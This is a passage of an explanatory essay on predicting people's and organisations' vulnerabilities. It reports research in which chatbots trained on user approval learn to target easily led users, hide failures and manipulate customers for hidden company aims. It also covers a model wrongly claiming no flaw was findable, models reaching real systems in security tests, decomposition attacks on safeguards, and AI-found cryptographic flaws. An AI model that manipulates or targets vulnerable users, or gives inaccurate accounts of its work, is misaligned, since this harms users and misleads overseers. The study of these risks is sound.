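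Williams and colleagues then tested a more realistic version of the first setting, in which 98% of users gave sensible ratings and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in this small group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Some invented ratings out of 10 show why such a small group is enough.

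| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from independent users (98%) | Rating from easily led users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only easily led users | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Targeting gets the best average, so training favours it. The average is just 0.1 points higher than with honesty, so a developer watching that figure would see only a slight improvement.

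A chatbot will seldom be certain whether a user is easily led. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points if the user is easily led and loses 5 if not, so it raises the expected rating whenever the chance that the user is easily led is above 50%. Training can therefore produce a chatbot that acts as if it were forecasting each user's susceptibility and encouraging those above 50%, even if it never states a probability.

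The chatbot could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In one variation, half the users were easily led but their opening messages gave no sign of it, so the chatbot could learn this only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily led users and 20% of those with others. In another variation, the only other difference between the groups was that easily led users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this preference to tell them apart. Deleting a label such as "gullible" from a user's file would do little to protect that user if the chatbot can infer the same thing from other information.

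The usual safeguards worked badly. The chatbot trained with 2% easily led users did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In the version where every user was easily led, adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but for bookings the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about the failed tool.

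All of these results came from simulated users that the researchers had instructed to reward bad advice. They show that training on user approval can produce targeting, but not that any commercial chatbot has learned it. The evidence that real users sometimes reward harmful replies is stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

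*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers usually could not see whether any harm followed, and they did not test whether Claude singled out users who were easy to influence.

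Other kinds of success can create the same incentive. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) finds that optimising language models to win sales, votes or social media engagement can unintentionally make them misaligned. It also notes that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing or disinformation, which gives companies less reason to prevent it.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

A company can make a chatbot manipulative by telling it what to promote, even if training hasn't made it so. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 233 people. Participants considered invented situations involving either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They then talked to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option,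 or one with both that aim and a set of psychological tactics.

In the emotional situations, 42.3% of people switched to a harmful option after talking to the assistant with only a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% for the neutral assistant. For the financial decisions, the corresponding figures are 62.3% and 35.8% in the paper's summary but 61.4% and 28.3% in its results section, so the increase was between 26 and 33 percentage points. Also giving the assistant psychological tactics did not detectably increase harmful choices. About 87% of participants found the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful.

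The decisions were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health put them at particular risk of distress, so the trial is a poor guide to how much someone like Joan would lose. It also provides little evidence about the danger of prediction, because the assistants steered many people without first working out who was susceptible. For financial decisions, lower self-esteem was the only personal trait with a statistically significant link to harmful choices.

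Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether chatbots with a hidden aim would use a customer's troubles to achieve it. They asked 15 models to recommend one of two options in 540 everyday decisions, then added an instruction from an invented company to promote the other option. In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the airline's instruction, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

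Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who mentioned a problem with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Among the nine open-weight models, the instruction increased exploitation of the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for people short of money than for people with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. For the newest of the three Gemini models tested, these gaps were 21.6 and 19.4 points. Customers who said they didn't understand the product were exploited slightly less than those who said they did.

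Two OpenAI models did much better. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies when openly told to, but exploited customers' finances less when they were short of money. It advised one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Both GPT-5.4-mini and the model that promoted the voucher had detected that the customer was struggling, but only GPT-5.4-mini used that information to help.

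The test measured what the chatbots wrote in single replies to invented customers, not what real customers would have bought. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. The harm to customers may therefore not rise in proportion to how often a model exploits them.

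### What the platform cases established

The best-known claim that a platform predicted vulnerability comes from a leaked Facebook document. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported that Facebook executives had told an advertiser the company could detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated, anxious or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had used it to target advertisements.

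The document is evidence that Facebook staff studied young people's emotions and saw commercial value in the results. It doesn't establish that the predictions were accurate or that anyone acted on them. Advertisers can exploit even aggregated data. If teenagers' confidence is lowest on certain days, an advertiser can time a beauty campaign for those days without identifying anyone.

Recent court cases have mostly been about addictive design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications, according to This Was News' *News on March 26, 2026* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports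 that the verdict survived a challenge in June. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The jury had to decide whether defective design had harmed her, which it could do without deciding whether software had predicted she was vulnerable. Endless scrolling, for example, works the same way for every user and needs no prediction. The verdict therefore matters to companies that design addictive products, but it is little evidence of how accurately they can identify vulnerable people.

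In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims by US states. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) and *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) give slightly different maximum payments. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The company also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, and called on TikTok and YouTube to join it in setting time limits for teenagers.

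The settlement didn't establish that Meta predicted or targeted individual weaknesses, because it resolved the dispute without a court deciding whether the allegations were true. A time limit would reduce the harm either way. But it wouldn't change the ranking formula, so a teenager allowed an hour could still spend it on whatever the formula predicts will be hardest to stop watching.

### Limiting forecasts that nobody states

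A chatbot can internally use a forecast of how gullible Joan is to decide how to talk to her, and a recommender can use one to fill her feed. Training the chatbot to refuse when a stranger asks how gullible she is would not prevent either use. Protecting her requires changing what each system's training rewards and restricting what the system may do with its predictions.

A company could design its recommender to give more weight to what users say they want and penalise it for shifting their preferences. It could also stop using raw approval ratings as the main reward for its chatbot. These changes are likely to reduce engagement, as the penalty did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, so a company whose income depends on engagement has a reason to avoid them.

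Restrictions on use can work even when the training objective is flawed. A company could forbid its chatbot to present a customer's distress as a reason to buy, or bar its recommender from showing investment offers to people who seem easy to defraud. New York's proposed ban on AI-customised gambling bonuses is one such restriction. The European Union goes further and bans some manipulative AI practices outright.

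Someone also has to check that the restrictions work, and average scores can miss harm to a small group. A better test is to send a system pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user seems vulnerable, and compare the replies. Outsiders can do some of this checking. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that told exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy, using only the customer's message and the reply. But when the company had told the chatbot to hide its aim, detectors not trained on such cases could barely tell whether the pitch came from a company's instruction. The researchers suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their chatbots' commercial goals so auditors could look them up.

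Removing these internal forecasts altogether would be a mistake, even if it were possible. If Joan tells a chatbot that her bank has just rung and she must move her savings within the hour, the chatbot should recognise that she is frightened and may be about to lose her money. It can then urge her to hang up and call the number on the back of her card.

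## Predicting weak points in organisations: security flaws and competitors

Security forecasts are easier to share than forecasts about people, because the organisation at risk can usually repair the weakness. Security specialists have published such forecasts every day since January 2021. Forecasts about rival companies raise different problems, partly because customers and investors often benefit when someone exposes a company's weakness.

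### Which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a known software flaw in the next 30 days. Anyone can download the scores free from FIRST, an international association of security teams. Defenders need the scores because they cannot repair every flaw at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the typical company repaired only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Over six and a half years, though, attackers were seen using only 6.4% of published flaws.

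Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, which used 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its type, its age, who made the software, how much people discussed it on Twitter and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. A machine-learning program compared these facts with 6.4 million records from security sensors, each showing that someone had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. The program learned which combinations of facts tend to come before attacks, and it uses them to estimate the probability that a flaw will be attacked.

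The model recalculates every score daily, so a score can change quickly. One flaw published in December 2025 scored 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. In March 2026 the US government added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Many organisations rank flaws by severity instead, using a rating out of 10 called CVSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the company that builds the model, compares the two methods on about 239,000 flaws. Fixing every flaw rated 7 or more for severity would take about 121,000 repairs and cover 74.6% of the flaws that attackers used in the following 30 days. EPSS could cover roughly the same share with about 14,000 repairs. Nearly half of those would be for flaws that attackers went on to use, compared with 6% under the severity rule. The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's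 *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy, up from 0.514 for the fourth. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, independently tested the fourth version and got less favourable results. They ranked flaws 30 days after publication and checked which ones entered the US catalogue in the next 180 days. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 were later added. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of these, fewer than half, while the top 5% by severity included 5. For early 2026, the counts were 3 of 11 for EPSS and 4 of 11 for severity. This reversal means little, because so many flaws shared the same severity rating that breaking ties differently could have changed the severity count to anything from 1 to 5.

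*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of the flaws in the catalogue had ever scored above 50% before they were added. But 50% is a very high threshold for an event as rare as exploitation, and a security team that waits for it is using the forecast badly. With the third version, repairing every flaw that scored above 8.8% would have covered 82% of the flaws attackers used in the following month.

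Attackers can read the scores too. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers might switch to low-scoring flaws that defenders have put off repairing, though the researchers knew of no evidence that this had happened. Attackers learn little from the scores, which mostly summarise public information and what attackers are already doing. An attacker also needs only one flaw that works, while a hospital may have to choose which of thousands to repair. The ranking is therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers, whereas a ranked list of people like Joan is more useful to fraudsters than to those trying to protect them.

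### Forecasts that name the organisation

An EPSS score of 60% means that attackers will probably try the flaw on somebody, but it doesn't identify the victim. A hospital that doesn't use the software is not at risk from the flaw. Other models predict which organisations will be breached. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) did this using 258 features of an organisation's network that anyone could measure from outside. The model caught about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If 2% of organisations were going to have an incident, about 16% of those flagged would have one, much like the fraud list in the earlier example.

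Companies now sell such forecasts. Bitsight's *Security ratings correlate to breaches* reports that, among 27,458 companies the firm rated, those rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. Bitsight has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because badly maintained systems are often visible from outside. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) extends the approach to smaller firms by using data on the technologies they visibly run, which is easier to collect for millions of firms than network scans.

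Insurers can use these ratings to set premiums, and hospitals can use them to avoid careless suppliers, but a ransom gang could also use them to choose whom to attack. A rated organisation also learns less from its rating than from an EPSS score, because its engineers can't work out what to repair from "you are likely to be breached". A sensible policy would give each organisation its own rating and the reasons for it, and let insurers and customers see the ratings of firms they deal with. A public ranking of the weakest hospitals would add little protection and make it much easier for criminals to find targets.

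### Telling the owner first

Knowledge of a new flaw is more dangerous than any rating, because the owner may have no defence against it yet. Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

Coordinated disclosure immediately tells the party that can fix a security flaw about it, but withholds the information from the public for a limited time. Publishing the flaw at once would help attackers before anyone could respond. Keeping it secret forever would leave users unaware that they need to update, and an owner who faces no deadline may never fix it.

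An attack on HAWK in July 2026 showed how this can work when an AI model finds the weakness. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical way to prove that a message or website is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed it to resist attacks from future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard.

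Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

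2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

The attack on HAWK was about 67 million times faster than people had thought possible. Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break, but it would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and published it on 28 July, alongside an announcement on the standards body's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publication put no one at risk, and it stopped a weak scheme from becoming a standard. If an AI model had refused to look for the flaw, someone less scrupulous might have found it years later, when HAWK was protecting real websites.

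A weakness in a signature scheme already in use would be much harder to handle. Software companies can often repair a program within weeks, but replacing a signature scheme across banks, browsers and government systems can take years. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers don't yet know what to do in that situation. If the repair took five years, a 90-day disclosure deadline would make little sense, but it would also be unreasonable to expect the weakness to stay secret that long.

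Finding flaws with AI also makes secrets harder to keep, because other people can run similar models. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone else finds the same flaw. Over a three-month repair period, the chance is about 3%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance becomes

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why faster discovery calls for shorter deadlines, even though it also gives owners more to repair. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

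Checking the results also takes time. Mythos improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model had at first refused to attempt the problem, saying that nobody could improve on existing attacks. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep trying, so an AI system's claim that a design has no findable weakness should offer little reassurance.

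Coordinated disclosure cannot work the same way for Joan. Her bank could tell her that she is at risk and help her set up safeguards, but publishing her score will never be harmless.

### Restricting models that find flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company says the model could find and exploit flaws in almost all the software it was pointed at. Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The model was still unreleased in late July, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

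OpenAI made more use of verified access, which means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a capability. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified security professionals use its models for defensive work they might otherwise refuse. In April it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests.

Both approaches try to give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they can use it. If a company repairs 15.5% of its open flaws each month, the share still open after four months is

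0.845⁴ = 51%

A good security team would remove more than half of the risk by repairing the most dangerous flaws first. But a small hospital outside the programme might not start until its suppliers issued updates. Restricting a model for a few months is worthwhile mainly if someone uses that time to get repairs installed as well as find more flaws.

A restriction also covers only one company's models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers using open models can ignore what Anthropic or OpenAI allows, and illegal resellers undermine checks on who the user is.

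AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but the NCSC did not think it had given the attackers new abilities. The agency said the weaknesses they used were familiar, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that this might change. For now, the main effect seems to be that organisations can no longer rely on their mistakes going unnoticed.

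A list of weak organisations may also become less useful to attackers if attacks become cheap. A gang that needs a skilled person for a week per target has to choose its targets carefully. If software can try thousands of organisations at almost no cost, the gang can attack them all and see which attacks succeed. Withholding the list would then protect hospitals less than it used to, even though they would need to know their own weaknesses more than before.

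Restricted release could still be valuable for the most capable models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If cheap open models reach that level, the finding that attackers have no new abilities may no longer hold.

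Defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief cited in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker can tolerate many failed attempts, but a hospital that lets an AI agent change its network may shut down its own wards. Martin also reports that models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, so limiting who can use a model does not remove the risk from the developer's own experiments.

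### What a company may learn about its rivals

A business can lawfully read its competitors' accounts, patents and job adverts, track their prices, interview their former customers, and buy their products and take them apart. It can also feed this information into a model that predicts when a rival will run short of cash. Whether the work is lawful depends mainly on how the company gets the information and what it does with the forecast.

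In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Act allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, but not theft, bribery, lying or persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. Competition law also limits how a company can use a forecast that a rival is weak. A dominant American company may respond by cutting prices, but it risks breaking the law if it sells below cost to drive the rival out and is likely to recover its losses later through higher prices.

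The law can protect information even when it is visible. In 1969 someone hired photographers to fly over a chemical plant that du Pont was building in Texas, where the unfinished roof left a secret process exposed. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that du Pont could sue, although the aircraft had broken no aviation rule, because covering the whole site during construction would have been unreasonably expensive. A company that uses AI to reconstruct a rival's secret from scraps of public information might face a similar argument, but most forecasts of weakness do not come close to raising it.

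Firms have a weaker claim than people to protection from predictions about their weak points. A company cannot feel frightened or humiliated, and its owners chose to take a commercial risk. Many countries require companies to publish accounts in return for limited liability, which protects the owners' personal wealth if the business fails. A firm can also hire experts to fix its problems. And if every firm could keep its weak points secret, customers would lose much of the benefit of competition.

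Companies employ people, and some consist of only one person. A forecast that a self-employed plumber will soon be desperate for cash is a forecast about that plumber. A forecast that a hospital can't survive a week without its computers matters more to its patients than to its owners. An AI system should therefore consider who would suffer if someone exploited the weakness, even when the subject of the forecast is legally a company.

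### Nessie, Onavo and Hell

Three well-known disputes involve information about competitors, and in each of them the most serious complaint concerns harm to ordinary people.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which products other online shops would make more expensive if Amazon raised its own price. The FTC says Amazon then raised those prices, kept them high after the other shops followed, and earned more than $1 billion in extra profit.

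Such a forecast can be valuable. Suppose Amazon sells 1,000 toasters a week, makes $2 on each, and is considering raising the price by $2.

| | Toasters sold | Profit on each | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays the same | 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |
| Price rises and rivals follow | 950 | $4 | $3,800 |
| Price rises and rivals do not follow | 300 | $4 | $1,200 |

If p is the chance that rivals follow, the rise pays when

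3,800p + 1,200(1 − p) > 2,000

which means that p must be above about 31%. The forecast need not be very accurate, particularly if Amazon can quickly reverse a rise that fails. The rivals also earn more when they follow, so they have little reason to complain. Shoppers pay the higher prices, although the forecast is not about them.

Amazon says the FTC grossly mischaracterises Nessie. According to the company, the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and was scrapped years ago because it didn't work as intended. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and a year later a federal judge allowed its claims to go forward. The court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

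The dispute over Facebook is about how it got its information. In 2013 it bought Onavo, an Israeli company that promised its app would protect users' data by sending their internet traffic through Onavo's servers. The app also recorded which other apps people used and for how long. Internal documents that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Facebook used Onavo's data to track the growth of rivals, including WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014. A company that can see a small competitor growing long before the public does will have time to copy or buy it.

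Facebook replied that companies have used market research services for years and that it had told Onavo's users what it collected. But in July 2023 an Australian court ordered two subsidiaries of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay A$20 million for misleading consumers in marketing the app. The FTC cited Onavo in its attempt to break up Meta. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, mainly because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling did not settle whether it is fair to watch rivals through an app that people installed for privacy. Market research on volunteers who understood what they were agreeing to could have produced similar forecasts without deceiving anyone.

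Uber's programme, known inside the company as "Hell", tracked individual workers. The Information reported in April 2017 that Uber had used fake passenger accounts to locate drivers for its rival Lyft, and had identified those who drove for both companies. It could then offer them bonuses to favour Uber. The drivers may have gained from the bonuses, since workers normally benefit when companies compete for them by paying more. But they had not agreed to let Uber follow their movements, and a record of where someone starts and ends each working day can reveal where they live.

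Uber said later in 2017 that it was cooperating with an investigation by federal prosecutors in New York, who never announced charges over the programme. A Lyft driver also sued, and a judge dismissed the first complaint in August 2017 but allowed an amended one. If Uber had estimated from public surveys how many drivers worked for both companies, it would have learned something useful about Lyft without tracking anybody.

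### When exposing a weakness serves the public

Short sellers make money by exposing weak companies. They borrow shares and sell them, then profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. This gives them a reason to look for fraud that managers, auditors and shareholders would prefer not to find. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate, but a company can answer a published accusation, and investors can check the evidence.

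Protecting a firm from its critics can hurt investors, as happened with the German payments company Wirecard. Short sellers and the Financial Times had raised doubts about its accounts for years. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned investors from taking new short positions in its shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against journalists and short sellers. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, and it collapsed. Investors who had bought shares in the meantime and kept them lost most of their money.

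Insolvency forecasts can warn people about honest companies too. The economist Edward Altman published the best-known formula in 1968:

Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital, B is the profit the company has kept over the years, C is its yearly profit before interest and tax, and E is its sales, each divided by total assets. D is the market value of its shares divided by its debts and other liabilities. A score below 1.81 signals distress, and one above 2.99 suggests safety. A manufacturer with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 scores

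0.12 + 0.14 + 0.165 + 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.725

and falls just inside the danger zone. In Altman's original sample of 66 manufacturers, the formula classified 95% correctly a year ahead. But half of those companies had gone bankrupt, which is far more than in any normal year, so most real companies it flags may well survive.

False alarms about insolvency can do more damage than false alarms about software flaws. If suppliers believe that a healthy manufacturer is about to fail, they may demand payment in advance and drain the cash it needs to survive. Banks are especially vulnerable to such fears. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day after learning of its losses. The losses were real, but the speed of the withdrawals left the bank no time to raise money. A system that forecasts insolvency should therefore state how often it is wrong and be more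 careful about announcing that a bank is failing than about answering one supplier's question.

A supplier selling on credit has a strong claim to a forecast of whether the customer can pay. Large lenders already run their own insolvency models, so withholding forecasts mostly disadvantages people who can't afford such models. Suppose a carpenter is about to deliver $30,000 of furniture to a hotel chain on credit. If a language model can infer from the published accounts that the chain may not be able to pay, it should explain the risk, even though the chain would prefer it didn't.

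## The information hazard argument for withholding

The information hazard argument for withholding is that true information can do more harm than good if the wrong people get it. A carpenter who learns that a hotel chain may not be able to pay can avoid a large loss, and few people could do much damage with that information. A list of pensioners ranked by how readily they would answer a fake prize letter could be just as accurate and far more dangerous.

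In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition leaves out harm that someone is right to cause, such as the harm to a criminal when the police learn where he is hiding. Harm to a company's managers is likewise no reason to withhold a forecast that its accounts are false, as Wirecard's were.

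Bostrom sorts hazards by the form the information takes and by how it does harm. Nine of his types fit the forecasts discussed here.

| Hazard | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details make harm possible | A list of names, phone numbers and fraud scores |
| Idea | A general idea is enough | The suggestion that recently bereaved people are easier to defraud |
| Attention | Someone picks out the most potent of many known facts | A ranking of public anti-vaccine posts by predicted effect |
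| Enemy | Someone hostile becomes stronger | A ransom gang learns which hospital has no working backups |
| Competitiveness | A rival becomes stronger, perhaps without meaning any harm | An airline learns which routes a competitor can't afford to defend |
| Information asymmetry | One side of a deal knows more than the other | Only people who know they have high fraud scores buy fraud insurance, so premiums rise until the market collapses |
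| Psychological reaction | The news hurts the person who hears it | Joan learns that a program rates her as easy to fool |
| Embarrassment | Other people learn something humiliating | Joan's neighbours see her score |
| Infrastructure misuse | A system that works as intended serves a harmful purpose | A dishonest employee uses a bank's fraud-prevention database to choose victims |

Attention hazards matter most for forecasts, which often draw on information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of options, and a ranking shortens the search. GPT-4's ranking of anti-vaccine posts was therefore hazardous even though the posts were already online.

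Idea hazards are usually milder than data hazards. A chatbot can explain why bereaved people are at risk without naming any of them, and families need that explanation to protect their relatives. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly bars detailed instructions for building a bomb but supports open debate on difficult subjects. The company's 2025 rules also list informational hazards as restricted content, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

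Bostrom does not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thinks the best response is often to do nothing. Nearly every useful forecast fits somewhere in the table, so finding a hazard can't by itself justify a refusal.

### Weighing benefit against harm

A simple rule is to answer a question if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

Here q is the share of askers who would use the answer to do harm. The benefit b is how much the answer helps a well-meaning asker and anyone they are trying to protect. The harm h is the extra damage a malicious asker does with the answer, including damage to people like Joan who take no part in the conversation. Suppose b is 10 and h is 500.

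| Malicious askers (q) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | Yes |
| 3% | 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 | 0.03 × 500 = 15 | No |

The two sides are equal when

q = b ÷ (b + h) = 10 ÷ 510 ≈ 2%

If one malicious asker does enough harm to cancel the benefit to 50 honest ones, the model should refuse even when 97% of the people asking mean well.

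Substitutes lower h. If a fraudster could do 450 of the 500 units of damage with some other tool, the answer adds only 50, and the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. People often defend answering on the grounds that the information is available elsewhere. But honest askers may be able to use the substitute too, and if it gives them nine-tenths of the benefit, b falls to 1 and the threshold returns to 2% (1 ÷ 51). A substitute is a reason to answer only if it reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit. Some substitutes do, because a criminal may be willing to buy a stolen list or run a model with its safeguards removed, which Joan's daughter would not do.

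Checking who is asking lowers q. Suppose 1,000 people want the answer, 30 of them malicious, and a check of identity and purpose admits 95% of the honest people and 20% of the malicious ones.

| Policy | Total benefit | Total harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,700 | 15,000 | −5,300 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer those who pass the check | 9,215 | 3,000 | 6,215 |

The check cuts q from 3% to about 0.6%, well below the threshold. It also turns away about 49 honest people. Joan's daughter could easily be one of them, because she has a good reason to ask but no professional credentials.

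*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system can't settle borderline requests without knowing who is asking and why. It also describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones. A fraudster who can't get a model to rank a customer list might ask which customers enter competitions, which live alone and which have recently lost a spouse. Each answer has a fairly low h, so a model that applies the rule to one question at a time could supply the whole ranking.

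### Whether the forecast subject can act in time

Scientists face a similar problem when they publish research. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and in the argument that followed, both the company and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think those ideas often transfer badly to AI.

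How much publishing a discovery helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. A small-time fraudster with a stolen list fits that description better than an established fraud ring with years of response records. How much publication helps defenders depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

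Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many computers install repairs automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

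Shevlane and Dafoe expect weaknesses in social life to be even harder to repair. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to abandon. Warning everyone to be suspicious also has a drawback, because people may stop believing things that are true.

People can't quickly get rid of weaknesses such as grief and loneliness. If Joan had just lost her husband, a forecast might correctly identify the next few months as the time she is most vulnerable to fraud, but knowing this wouldn't help her grieve any faster, and a fraudster would need only one phone call. Her bank could still protect her while she is grieving, for example by delaying large payments to new recipients, and it could do this for all its customers at once. A susceptibility forecast therefore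 helps defenders more than fraudsters when it goes to someone who controls the payment or the phone line, but helps fraudsters more when anyone can get it.

A persuasion forecast often describes thousands of people who will never see it. They can't prepare themselves for a false claim about vaccines, but a health agency that has the forecast can publish a reply in advance. To work, the reply has to reach people before the propagandist does, and the propagandist chooses when to start. Companies vary more in their ability to act on a forecast, since a manufacturer with six months of cash left has time to cut costs or find investors, but a bank facing a run does not.

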